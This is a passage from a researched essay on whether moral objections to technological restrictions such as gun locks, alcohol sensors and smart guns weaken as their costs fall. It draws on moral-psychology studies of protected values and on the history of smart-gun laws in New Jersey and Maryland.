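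In 1996 Lessig expected American courts to allow the worm, because they mainly considered how much a search burdened the innocent, as they had with drug dogs sniffing at airports. The difficulty of searching had once protected people's privacy, but "friction doesn't convert to a right". By 2006 Lessig was willing to allow automated searches if officials disclosed their purpose, someone certified that the program did nothing else, and a judge approved any action that followed. He would also let officials use the results for other purposes only in very limited cases. These conditions address the fear of misuse, but not the objection that the search itself is an insult.

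In an older case, *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment covered wiretaps. Chief Justice Taft held that it did not, because the police had not trespassed on anyone's property. Justice Brandeis replied that trespass had mattered only because it was once the sole effective way to invade people's privacy. The Court did not adopt Brandeis's view until 1967, which shows how long a latent ambiguity can take to resolve. Wiretapping had removed the physical intrusion, but the objection survived. This counts against the claim that moral objections track cost if cost includes only physical intrusions such as broken doors and searched drawers, but the claim can easily explain the case if cost also includes the exposure of innocent people's conversations.

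People may not have a hidden principle to discover. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, argue that uncertainty about what is right helps explain why new technologies are so disruptive. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, thinks the disruption can go deeper, because people may lose the ability to "go on in the same way". If so, there may be no fact about whether allowing the worm would follow the old rule or break it. People would have to decide what their rule means, much as Lessig says Americans must now do with their Constitution. Someone who accepted a perfect lock after opposing a crude one might then be making a vague principle more definite, which the residents in the example never do.

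### How technology changes moral views

Danaher and Sætra give the fullest account of how technology changes what people think is right. They list six mechanisms, only one of which involves falling costs. For each mechanism, the table gives an example from their paper and a possible parallel for device restrictions.

| What the technology changes | Danaher and Sætra's example | A parallel for device restrictions |
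|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators made it possible to preserve organs after brain death | A lock gives lawmakers an alternative to a ban |
| The costs of a decision | Contraception made sex less risky | A better sensor blocks fewer lawful uses |
| Who people have relationships with | Robots may become companions | A driver has to satisfy a car instead of a police officer |
| What people expect of each other | Email created a duty to reply quickly | Passengers come to expect an alcohol sensor |
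| The balance of power | Recording devices help both governments and their critics | A manufacturer gains control over an owner |
| How people see things | Ultrasound made the fetus visible to its parents | Counts of blocked trips make drunk driving more visible |

If people stop objecting to a restriction after the technology improves, any of these might be the reason. The same improvement can also lead one person to drop an objection and another to form a new one. A more reliable lock, for example, would block fewer lawful shots but give more power to whoever controls it.

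The alcohol interlock shows why power matters separately from cost. Danaher and Sætra point out that it removes the option of driving drunk but gives someone else the option of installing it. A man who chooses to install one in his own car takes the same breath test and faces the same false refusals as a man who installs one under a court order, but the court made the choice for the second man.

Contraception, which weakened norms of chastity, is the standard example of falling costs. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the annual risk of unwanted pregnancy from as much as 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent. In the essay on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes this as uncoupling a benefit from its cost. Women had borne most of that cost, and the norms had applied mainly to them.

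The history only partly fits the claim that moral objections track cost, though. Danaher notes that society still judges women more harshly than men for the same behaviour, so the objection has outlived much of the risk. The stigma of having a child outside marriage also weakened, which is harder to explain by cost because contraception did not make such a child any easier to raise. Danaher and Sætra cite an explanation by the economist Marina Adshade. As sex before marriage became normal, some couples used no contraception and for others it failed, so more children were born to unmarried parents, and the objection seems to have faded as people got used to it.

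The uncoupling failed with OxyContin. Its maker, Purdue, coated the pills to release the drug over 12 hours and prevent a sudden high, but users found ways around the coating. Danaher suggests that doctors became less wary of the drug while they believed Purdue's promise, and that taking opioids may now carry more moral disapproval than before. Bayer had similarly sold heroin as a safer alternative to morphine a century earlier. If Danaher is right, attitudes depend on the costs people believe exist, and a broken promise can leave an objection stronger than it was originally. A company that advertised a gun lock as free of false refusals would take the same risk.

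Danaher and Sætra also hypothesize that technology often lowers the immediate costs of a choice and raises the long-term ones. The convenience of cars was obvious, but people took decades to understand how cars harmed the air and the climate. An early fall in objections to a device restriction might therefore not last.

One uncoupling can also change several objections at once. Danaher expects that if companies could make meat without slaughter, people would object less to eating meat but more to killing animals for it. An accurate gun lock might have a similar effect. People would object less to using the lock to restrict guns, but they might object more to a ban, because a milder alternative existed. They might also object more to someone who insisted on owning a gun without the lock.

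The descriptive reading also has to specify how to measure an objection. Digital services did the opposite of uncoupling by joining convenience to surveillance. Complaints about privacy grew, and the European Union passed a strict data-protection law. But people kept using the services, and Danaher suspects that privacy will continue to shrink. The objection rose with the cost if we measure it by complaints and laws, but it hardly changed if we measure it by what people did.

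*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) adds that technology affects moral views through the concepts people use to describe it. Ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had permanently stopped working, but doctors could justify removing organs from such a patient only after people accepted the concept of "brain death". Familiar concepts can also keep moral views steady. Someone who thinks of a school lock as a safety catch will probably be satisfied if it works well, while someone who thinks of it as disarming citizens may object just as much however well it works.

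### Explaining a change and justifying it

Danaher and Sætra say they are describing what people believe and do, not claiming that what is really right has changed. Their examples can therefore support the descriptive reading, but they can support the justifying one only when combined with a moral argument.

At least three accounts fit the history of contraception:

- The old rule against sex before marriage was justified by the risk of unwanted children, so people were right to abandon it when the risk fell.
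- The rule was never justified, and the risk of pregnancy only made people afraid to break it.
- The rule is still justified, and contraception made it more tempting to ignore.

Danaher and Sætra report that in countries where religious codes still condemn sex before marriage, most people ignore those codes. Supporters of the first account would call this good sense, while supporters of the third would call it weakness. We can't tell which judgment is right from survey data on how attitudes changed.

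When people stop objecting to something after circumstances change, it would help to know whether those circumstances were their reason for objecting. A parent in 1900 who opposed sex before marriage because it left children without support had a reason that depended on how often pregnancy followed, while a parent who opposed it because God forbade it did not. The same test works for device restrictions. If someone opposes a school lock because the neighbours couldn't defend themselves, a more accurate lock answers the objection. If someone says the government has no business deciding where a gun works, then drops the complaint in return for a discount on the gun, the discount explains why they dropped it but doesn't answer the objection.

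Changes that nobody argues about are especially hard to interpret. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) observes that when technology changes people's values, the result may be public controversy or a new routine adopted with little debate. Lessig gives an example of the second. In 1996 the novelist Vernor Vinge told a conference about a future of "ubiquitous law enforcement", in which computer networks gave governments almost perfect control. The audience found it terrifying. Ten years later, Lessig wrote, much of that control seemed quite reasonable to many people. They might have learned that its costs were lower than the audience had feared, or they might have just got used to it. If moral objections track cost, the first explanation should be right, but an observer would see the objection fade in either case.

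Anyone who tries to settle the matter by asking whether people's views improved will be using present-day standards, which the same history helped to form. According to a summary on TU Delft's website of another paper by Lane, the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher try to avoid this circularity by relying only on formal features, so that they don't have to assume that today's values are correct.

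One such feature might be whether people changed their minds because of accurate information. Doctors who relaxed about opioids because of Purdue's misleading marketing fail that test. People who relaxed about sex because the pill really did prevent pregnancy pass it, although that alone doesn't prove them right. Another feature might be whether the people who bear the remaining costs had a say. For a school lock, those people would include neighbours whose guns it still disabled. A majority living far from any school could easily stop objecting without consulting them.

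Historical cases rarely isolate the effect of cost. By the time a lock becomes accurate, people have also grown used to it, its makers have advertised it for years, and some of its original opponents have died. A cleaner test is to ask people whether they object to a restriction, then ask them again while supposing it has no costs. Psychologists have run experiments like this on moral opposition that people describe as absolute.

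## Do people give up a moral objection when its costs are removed?

Many people say they would refuse certain actions however great the benefits. Psychologists call the values behind these statements protected values, because people protect them from trade-offs with money or anything else. For example, someone who says that no number of lives saved could justify a government lock in every gun is expressing a protected value. If people who say this mean it literally, a better lock would not change their minds, and the descriptive reading of the cost-tracking claim is false for them.

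### Values that people say they would never trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that protected values, which people refuse to trade off, come from rules about what a person may do and not from concern about the results. They predicted that people who refuse a trade-off will say that a small violation is as bad as a large one, care especially about their own part in it, feel obliged to act on the value, get angry at the thought of trading, and insist that no trade-off is really necessary. In five studies, all of these tended to accompany a refusal to trade. The pattern appeared even when participants had no way to let the experimenters know which values they were answering about, so posturing can't fully explain it. Lim and Baron found the same pattern when they gave one questionnaire to 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States.

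Baron and Spranca used one question to distinguish concern about one's own role in a harm from concern about the results. Participants imagined being able to buy stock in a company that did something they objected to, such as destroying forests. If they refused, someone else would buy it at the same price, so refusing would not prevent any of the destruction. People with protected values still tended to think that buying the stock was wrong. An engineer with a similar attitude to gun locks might refuse to design one no matter how few lawful shots it blocked.

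Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, challenged such statements in seven experiments, each with 46 to 63 participants, mostly students. In the first, an interviewer read out 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with pipes that contained lead. On average, participants called 57 per cent of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each one. They could do this for about half of their absolute answers but withdrew only 10 per cent of them.

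In a later experiment, some participants had to imagine such benefits for only half of the items. Their share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and hardly changed on the others. In another experiment, the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57 to 54 per cent. So a little thought changes some absolute answers, but not most of them.

People were more flexible when two protected values conflicted. Participants imagined that they were the US president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil-rights laws. Even when they had called both cuts unacceptable, they usually did not think it immoral to make one to avoid the other. In 23 per cent of these cases they said such choices could always be avoided, which looks like the wishful thinking Baron and Spranca had predicted.

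### When the harm becomes unlikely

Baron and Leshner's sixth experiment comes closest to testing whether moral objections depend on cost. They asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat had a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and a possible harm, such as a fatal allergy in one person per million or the extinction of a wild plant. Baron and Leshner varied the probability of each. They counted a participant as having a protected value in a case if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

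| Probability of the harm (benefit certain) | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who said they would accept no harm at all often approved the wheat when the harm was unlikely enough. Their approval fell as the risk rose, as other people's did, but it started lower.

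In the answers that Baron and Leshner used to identify protected values, participants said in 19 per cent of cases that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, and in 4 per cent that it was unacceptable even then. If removing the harm would satisfy nearly everyone, they objected to the harm and not to engineering wheat. However, the sample was only 49 paid volunteers, and Baron and Leshner had not picked them for opposing the technology. In another 16 per cent of cases, participants said that the wheat would be fine if they could be certain it was harmless, but that nobody could ever be certain, and people would have the same doubt about a perfect gun lock.

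Participants may have treated one in ten million as zero, so their approval may not show that they were willing to trade. Baron and Leshner therefore ran a seventh experiment that also varied the number of harms, from one to 125. People with protected values were again more willing to accept a smaller number, and the effect of the number did not differ significantly between them and other people. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

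The way researchers ask about quantity also affects the answer. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, used two methods. One replicated the earlier finding that people with protected values pay less attention to quantity, but with the other, those people paid more attention.

These results suggest that someone who says a gun must never fail in self-defence might accept a lock that failed once in ten million shots. They are less informative about someone who thinks the state has no right to control a gun, because a lock that wrongly blocks fewer shots would still be the state's lock in every gun.

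### The dispute over genetically modified food

Psychologists have studied absolute objections most closely in the case of genetically modified food. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. Opponents counted as absolutists if they agreed that genetically engineering plants and animals should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 were opponents, and 366 of those (71 per cent) were absolutists.

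Participants also imagined someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. Absolutists rated their disgust at 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence many opponents.

*No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Absolutists who thought the food was riskier wanted stricter rules. If they ignored consequences, their views on regulation should have had little to do with perceived risk. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, the link between perceived risk and support for regulation was 0.56 among absolutists and 0.41 among everyone else. The link between disgust and support for regulation was only 0.08 among absolutists, after Gray and Schein allowed for risk and anger.

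They calculated that perceived harm explained over 30 times as much of the variation as disgust. That figure is unreliable because people who felt disgusted also tended to see more harm, which makes it hard to tell how much each one explains. But the link with perceived harm doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

Gray and Schein also criticised the survey question. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great the benefits, and would struggle to imagine any, but they oppose it because it harms children. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may find it just as hard to imagine the safe food that the survey asks about, and may instead answer about the food they believe exists.

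Some respondents to the original survey also seem to have been confused. Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits.

Royzman and colleagues tested this in five new studies in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* They found that most apparent absolutists either misunderstood the question they were asked or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, absolutism fell to nearly zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, and most said they would welcome it there.

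This is good evidence that the 71 per cent figure is too high, but "nearly zero" may be too low. People who cannot imagine safe modified food may include its firmest opponents, and excluding them would make opponents look more flexible than they are. Imagining the food as both safe and useful also removes a risk and adds a benefit, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds.

People still often give absolute answers when researchers ask for them. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people. In the United States, 81 per cent of opponents said they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits, as did 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France. The opponents who gave this answer were also more willing than others to campaign against the food, so their answers do partly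 reflect how strongly they feel.

Supporters can give absolute answers too. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked supporters in a German sample of 636 people whether engineered crops should be allowed "regardless of how great the risks and how small the benefits". Opponents were more absolutist than supporters. But in a larger German survey of 3,025 people, Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, found that a substantial minority of supporters also called risks and benefits irrelevant. It is hard to believe that these supporters would allow a crop that poisoned everyone who ate it, so they probably meant that they were strongly in favour.

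Inbar and Waldhof then asked follow-up questions, and people who had given absolute answers often contradicted those answers. The two researchers concluded that an absolute answer expresses a strong moral belief and is not a literal statement of the policy someone wants. Inbar had also worked on the 2016 survey, so a researcher from each side of the dispute now doubts that these answers should be taken literally.

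### Which comes first, the harm or the objection?

Most opponents of modified food believe it is harmful, but researchers disagree about whether this belief causes their objection or results from it. If the belief causes the objection, proof that the food is safe should change their minds, but if it results from the objection, they may reject the proof. Gray and Schein favour the first explanation, and found that perceived harm accounted statistically for the link between disgust and support for regulation. But they analysed a single survey, which can't show whether the belief or the objection came first. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that beliefs about risk often follow from existing attitudes.

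The emotion involved may be a type of fear rather than disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found in *What lies beneath?* that absolute opposition was more closely related to the tendency to feel creeped out by strange and slightly abnormal things. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition responded specifically to arguments that addressed its moral grounds. That would count against the claim that moral objections track cost, since an argument about safety is an argument about cost.

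Gun owners might feel a similar unease about a gun that someone else can disable. That unease might lead them to overestimate how often the gun fails, even after engineers fixed the problem, so their objection would not fade.

The comparison with food is limited because opponents of modified food mostly want government restrictions, while opponents of gun locks want to avoid them. People also eat food, so disgust and fear of contamination may matter more than they would for a car or a gun.

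### What people say about alcohol sensors

There is much less evidence about device restrictions, and most of it comes from opinion surveys about alcohol sensors in cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Attitudes toward in-vehicle advanced alcohol detection technology* reports a telephone survey of a representative sample of American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought putting the technology in every vehicle was a good idea, "assuming the technology is reliable", and 30 per cent thought it was a bad one. Of those opponents, a third (about 10 per cent of all respondents) mentioned privacy or government interference, and a fifth said that not all drivers need screening.

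This suggests that some people would still object to a sensor that worked well. But the survey had no comparison group that heard about an unreliable sensor, so it can't show how many objections the word "reliable" removed. It also put privacy and government interference in the same category. Engineers could reduce the exposure of private information, but an objection to the government interfering at all might remain however much the sensor improved.

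The same survey found that 84 per cent supported interlocks for convicted drunk drivers. An interlock is more trouble to use than a passive sensor, so the burden on the user does not by itself explain which device people objected to more. They seem to care whether the user has done anything wrong.

In other polls, support for putting the technology in all new cars was 67 per cent (AASHTO Journal's *Survey*) and 91 per cent (an Ipsos poll reported in Automotive Fleet's *9 Out of 10 Americans Support Passive Technology to Halt Drunk Drivers*). The polls used different wording, so the gap is not evidence that costs changed anyone's mind.

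The AAA Foundation's *Attitudes Towards Impaired Driving Countermeasures* (2025) lists privacy, accuracy, inconvenience and the price of cars as threats to public acceptance. All four are costs, which fits the claim, but the list doesn't show how many people would accept a sensor if each cost were removed.

Patibandla and Greer (2025), in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment*, surveyed 115 Americans and found that they preferred systems that track eye movements to more restrictive ones such as alcohol detection. Many also wanted the car to process the data itself and keep them anonymous. The preference for eye tracking is slightly surprising, because a camera pointed at someone's face could collect more private information than an alcohol reading. People may mind being stopped from driving more than being watched, but the two technologies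 differ in several ways and the sample was small.

None of these surveys varied accuracy, privacy and price separately while keeping the restriction the same. Few, if any, published experiments have done so for alcohol sensors, speed limiters, smart guns or software that scans the photos on a phone.

### A direct test

Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Suppose researchers describe a law that requires an alcohol sensor in every new car, set to the legal limit and expected to save 10,000 lives a year. They first ask a large sample of adults whether they object and why. They then give each objector one description of the sensor, chosen at random, in which three features vary independently:

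| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| False refusals | One per driver per year; one per driver per decade; none |
| Intrusion | The car erases each reading; the car stores it; the car sends it to the police |
| Controller | Nobody can change the limit after sale; the manufacturer can; a government agency can |

There are 27 possible descriptions (3 × 3 × 3). Because chance decides who reads which, the researchers can compare everyone who read about yearly false refusals with everyone who read about none, and the other two features will balance out. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people they need:

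people per version of a feature ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who still object and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If about half still object and the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, they need 400 objectors for each version of a feature, or 1,200 for three versions. If 30 per cent of adults object at first, the researchers have to survey 4,000 people to find that many. Testing whether false refusals matter more under one controller than another would take several times as many people.

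Some objectors will give a milder answer the second time even if they learn nothing new, because people's answers vary from day to day. To account for this, a comparison group should answer the original question again. Both groups also need the option of refusing to choose, because forcing an answer would hide the moral objections the survey is meant to measure. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of attitudes to gene editing in the United States and Canada, cites earlier research in which people opted out of trade-offs they found morally repugnant.

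The researchers also have to check whether people believe the description. They could ask each person, after reading it, to estimate how many sober drivers out of 1,000 the sensor would stop in a year. Someone who reads "none" but guesses 50 may still be objecting to false refusals. Leaving these people out would create the same problem as Royzman's screening, because the most determined objectors may be the least willing to believe in a perfect sensor. The researchers should report the results with and without these people. They could also make the rate more believable, for example by adding that the manufacturer must pay $1,000 for every false refusal.

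The effect of who controls the device is harder to interpret. People might object to government control because they expect the agency to lower the limit later or misuse the readings, and both are costs. Participants should therefore also estimate how likely each one is. If people who expect neither still object more when the government is in charge, they probably object to its authority.

People can state an objection in a survey without giving anything up, so the researchers could also give each person $5 to keep or donate to a group campaigning against the law. Jauernig and colleagues used a similar measure and found that opponents of modified food were more willing to donate to their cause than supporters were to theirs.

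The most important group would be people who read that the sensor makes no false refusals, that the car erases its readings, and that nobody can change its limit, and who believed all three claims. If almost none of them still objected, the descriptive reading would be right about this sensor. If a third of them did, a large minority would be objecting to something other than the costs in the experiment. Either way, they would be predicting their reaction to a car they had never driven, and Gray and Schein point out that people are bad at such predictions. The researchers could ask them again after they had driven a car with the sensor for a year.

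## Did objections to smart guns change as the technology improved?

Smart guns use electronics to limit who can fire them or where. American gun owners have reacted to real designs for forty years, rather than to the perfect locks an experiment can ask people to imagine. The first designs relied on a transmitter in the owner's house, and the latest can recognise a face. If moral objections depend on cost, opposition should have weakened as the guns improved.

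### A handgun tied to the house

In 1984 the inventor John Martin designed a handgun that would fire only within range of a transmitter in the owner's home or shop. To keep a robber from stealing both and using the gun elsewhere, he designed the transmitter to stop working when moved and start again only after staying still for a long time, such as 24 hours.

Martin later patented a version that used a motion sensor and a clock instead of a transmitter. After the gun had lain still for 24 hours, someone could pick it up and fire it for the next five minutes. Then it locked until it had lain still for another day. A demonstration model existed by 1989. The design avoids the main weakness of satellite positioning because the gun receives no signals that an owner could forge.

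The gun's mistakes come from the rule itself, which would allow some crimes and prevent some self-defense. At 50 km/h a driver covers about 4 km in five minutes, so an owner could still rob a nearby shop. If someone picked up the gun and hid from an intruder for ten minutes, it would no longer fire. A murderer could leave the gun overnight in a hotel room overlooking the victim's office and shoot from there the next day.

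No company sold either version. Martin's guns seem to have provoked little organised opposition, perhaps because shops didn't stock them and no law required them.

### Colt's prototypes and New Jersey's law

In the 1990s, most research turned from where a gun was to who was holding it. Greene describes many teams that have built smart guns since the mid-1990s, with varying success. Colt used federal money to build prototype pistols that fired only near a radio transponder worn on the user's wrist, but it never put one on sale.

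Smith & Wesson was also working on a smart gun. In 2000 it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights group, supported a boycott of the company. The agreement also covered how dealers sold guns, so the boycott is weak evidence of what gun owners thought of smart guns.

In 2002 New Jersey passed its Childproof Handgun Law, which connected a future ban to the first sale of a smart gun. It was to work in three steps:

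1. A manufacturer delivers a smart handgun to a dealer anywhere in the United States.
2. New Jersey's attorney general decides that the gun meets the law's definition.
3. About three years after smart handguns go on sale, New Jersey dealers have to stop selling any other kind, except to the police.

Loretta Weinberg, one of the state senators behind the law, wanted it to encourage research and compared it to seat-belt laws. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that the law had the opposite effect. Gun-rights activists organised against any product that might start the countdown, and for nearly two decades no smart gun reached the American market. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because no company had sold Martin's gun in the 18 years before the law passed.

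### The Armatix iP1

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to enter the United States market with the iP1, a small .22-calibre pistol that fired only within 10 inches (25 cm) of a matching wristwatch. The pistol and watch together cost $1,798, more than four times as much as similar pistols.

The iP1 also worked poorly. *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (2023), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, describes an NRA test in which the pistol took 20 minutes to pair with its watch, then needed at least seven button presses and 12 seconds before it would fire. The testers never got through a ten-round magazine without a malfunction. The NRA was not a neutral tester, but The Trace also calls the iP1 an "unmitigated failure" because people could defeat its lock with magnets.

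Two shops, in California and Maryland, prepared to sell the iP1, but both backed out after a backlash that included boycotts and death threats. A sale at either shop might have triggered New Jersey's smart-gun mandate, which gave opponents a specific reason to care about shops in other states. The Maryland dealer thought it hypocritical for gun-rights supporters to try to keep a gun off the market. A year later, Fortune (2015) gave only the first name of another man involved in selling the iP1, because publicity could have ruined his business or endangered his life.

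The gun-control group Brady tried to make New Jersey apply its smart-gun law. In November 2014 the attorney general decided that the iP1 did not qualify, because anyone could fire the pistol when it was near its paired watch. Ordinary handguns therefore stayed on sale in New Jersey, though a gun that reliably recognised its owner might have ended those sales.

Weinberg came to see the law as a mistake. In 2015 she and her co-sponsor proposed letting shops keep selling ordinary handguns as long as they also stocked a smart one. NRA-ILA's *New Jersey* (2015) opposed this proposal too, comparing it to making car dealers offer self-driving technology. Governor Chris Christie vetoed the change twice, but his successor, Phil Murphy, signed a version of it in July 2019. It set up a commission to approve smart guns for a state roster. Once the first gun is on the roster, dealers will have 60 days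 to stock at least one approved model and put up a sign explaining its features.

### What is on sale in late 2026

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board decides which handguns the state's shops may sell. Its July 2026 report, *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology*, counted three smart guns on the American market. All three fire 9mm ammunition, which is more powerful than the iP1's.

| Gun | How it recognises the user | Price | Main weakness |
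|---|---|---|---|
| Armatix iP1 (2014, withdrawn) | Wristwatch | $1,798 | Slow to start; frequent misfires |
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Too bulky to carry; needs charging |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint or PIN | $995 | Maker recommends charging it daily |
| Free State Sentry | Ring with a radio tag | $1,895 to $3,495 | Checks the ring, not the person |

Biofire began taking orders for its smart gun in April 2023 and shipping it in 2024. The gun checks for a known fingerprint or face as soon as someone picks it up, and unlocks when it recognises either one. It then stays unlocked until the user puts it down. In SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023), Biofire's chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, said that authorised users "can simply pick the gun up and fire it". The LNK9 followed in March 2026 and can store up to 50 fingerprints. A sheriff's office in Texas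 uses the Sentry when transporting prisoners, because someone might try to grab an officer's gun.

Nobody outside the companies has published a failure rate for any of these guns. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) reports that the board knows of no independent evaluation of smart guns since 2013. When the board asked Biofire for third-party tests, the company could not or would not provide them.

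Such a test would be simple to design. If a gun unlocks in every one of n attempts, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that

true failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

A laboratory would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that the gun fails less than once in a thousand. The attempts would have to include wet, dirty and injured hands, because a fingerprint reader is most likely to fail on those.

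Maryland, California and Massachusetts have approved the Biofire gun, and Maryland approved the LNK9 in June 2026. These approvals let shops sell the smart guns but don't make anyone buy one.

New Jersey's 2019 law is still in force, but its requirement for dealers seems never to have taken effect. The commission approved performance standards in June 2023. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, the commission is still creating the process for adding guns to the roster, and no gun appears to be on the roster yet. Kloepfer told The Trace that Biofire would never apply, because forcing shops to stock its gun would turn them against it. New Jersey buyers can still choose any handgun that was legal before.

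### Reliability, price and remote disabling

Opponents object to smart guns on five grounds: reliability, price, remote disabling, mandates and the right to bear arms. Better engineering could address the first three.

Reliability is the most common worry. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* cites a Johns Hopkins survey in which 70 per cent of gun owners doubted that a smart gun would work when they needed it. Some opponents reject electronics altogether. The gun-rights author Kenneth Royce wrote that no defensive gun should rely on anything "more advanced than Newtonian physics". This is the kind of absolute statement that Baron and Leshner studied, but it seems to rest on a fear of failure. Ordinary pistols also jam, so Royce must already accept some risk that a gun won't fire.

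The fear that smart guns are unreliable has persisted since the iP1. Maryland's board wrote in 2026 that no smart gun had yet proved broadly reliable, even though the new guns avoid the iP1's slow start. This is only weak evidence against the cost-tracking claim, because buyers have no trustworthy figure for how far the risk has fallen. As with OxyContin, beliefs about a cost can matter more than the cost itself, and gun owners have heard confident promises about smart guns before.

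More than half of the gun owners in the Johns Hopkins survey worried about price. The cheapest smart gun now costs 45 per cent less than the iP1 did, before allowing for inflation, and Biometric Update describes its price as competitive with higher-end handguns. Only 18 per cent of the owners surveyed said they were likely to buy a smart gun given the extra cost, but declining to buy one is not a moral objection, and 79 per cent supported letting dealers offer both smart and conventional guns.

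Engineers responded most clearly to the objection that smart guns could be disabled remotely. The NRA asked why the iP1 had a "kill switch" that would let someone else disable it. Biofire left out Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*. Lodestar's LNK9 has Bluetooth so that owners can manage their guns, but it stores fingerprints on the gun and has no remote shut-off. An owner worried only about the police or a hacker switching off the gun remotely has much less reason to worry about these models.

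But the new designs created new objections. The Biofire gun's trigger sends an electronic signal instead of releasing a mechanical part. Members of the Maryland board feared that someone could reprogram the gun to fire automatically, as people already do with paintball guns by swapping a circuit board. They also pointed out that police laboratories need to test-fire guns from crime scenes. Investigations would be harder if Biofire couldn't unlock a gun for the police, but if the company had a way to unlock its guns, a thief might be able to unlock them too.

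### Mandates

The last two groups of objections are about who decides. According to NRA-ILA, the NRA doesn't object to people choosing to buy smart guns, only to the government forcing the technology on them. Taken literally, this principle doesn't depend on how good the gun is, because it would permit the voluntary sale of even a terrible smart gun and rule out a law requiring even an excellent one.

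New Jersey's 2002 law made voluntary sales and government force hard to separate. Under that law, the cost of letting a smart gun onto the market included the chance that ordinary handguns would disappear from New Jersey's shops:

net effect of a sale = gain to people who want a smart gun − (chance that it triggers the law × loss if it does)

Suppose a good smart gun would benefit its buyers by $1 million in total, and a poor one by $100,000. Suppose also that other buyers would lose $25 million if shops could sell only smart guns. The 2019 law would only require about 300 shops to stock one smart gun each. At $1,000 a gun, that would cost at most about $300,000, even if none sold.

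| Gun and law | Gain to buyers | Chance of triggering the law | Loss if triggered | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor gun, 2002 law | $0.1 million | 2% | $25 million | −$0.4 million |
| Good gun, 2002 law | $1 million | 90% | $25 million | −$21.5 million |
| Good gun, 2019 law | $1 million | 90% | $0.3 million | +$0.7 million |

In this example, better technology makes a sale more than 50 times as harmful under the old law. A person who cared only about costs to lawful owners would therefore oppose a good smart gun more strongly than a bad one. So the cost-tracking claim doesn't always predict that better technology will weaken objections. The prediction also depends on what the law will do once the technology works.

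The backlash of 2014 fits this version of the claim, even though the iP1 was a poor gun. When the threats began in the spring, opponents had good reason to fear that it would qualify, because the attorney general did not rule it out until November. The iP1's misfires alone can't explain the death threats against shopkeepers for stocking it, since unreliable products don't usually provoke such threats.

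After the law changed, voluntary sales met less hostility. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms praised Biofire for staying away from New Jersey's commission (*A smart move from a "smart gun" maker?*, 2023). A magazine run by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, reported the LNK9's launch as ordinary product news (Workman, *Lodestar Technology Introduces the LNK9 User-Authorized 9mm Platform*, 2026). In 2026 Biofire had a booth at GunCon, an event for enthusiasts. Some hostility remains. *LNK9*, published by Women's Outdoor News, a site that works with Lodestar to promote the gun, describes hateful comments and the loss of a few hundred followers, though these are much milder than death threats.

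The guns had also improved by then, and their makers had learned to oppose mandates in public, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. But Bearing Arms praised Biofire for avoiding a mandate, not for the accuracy of its sensors, which suggests that the legal change mattered more than the technical one.

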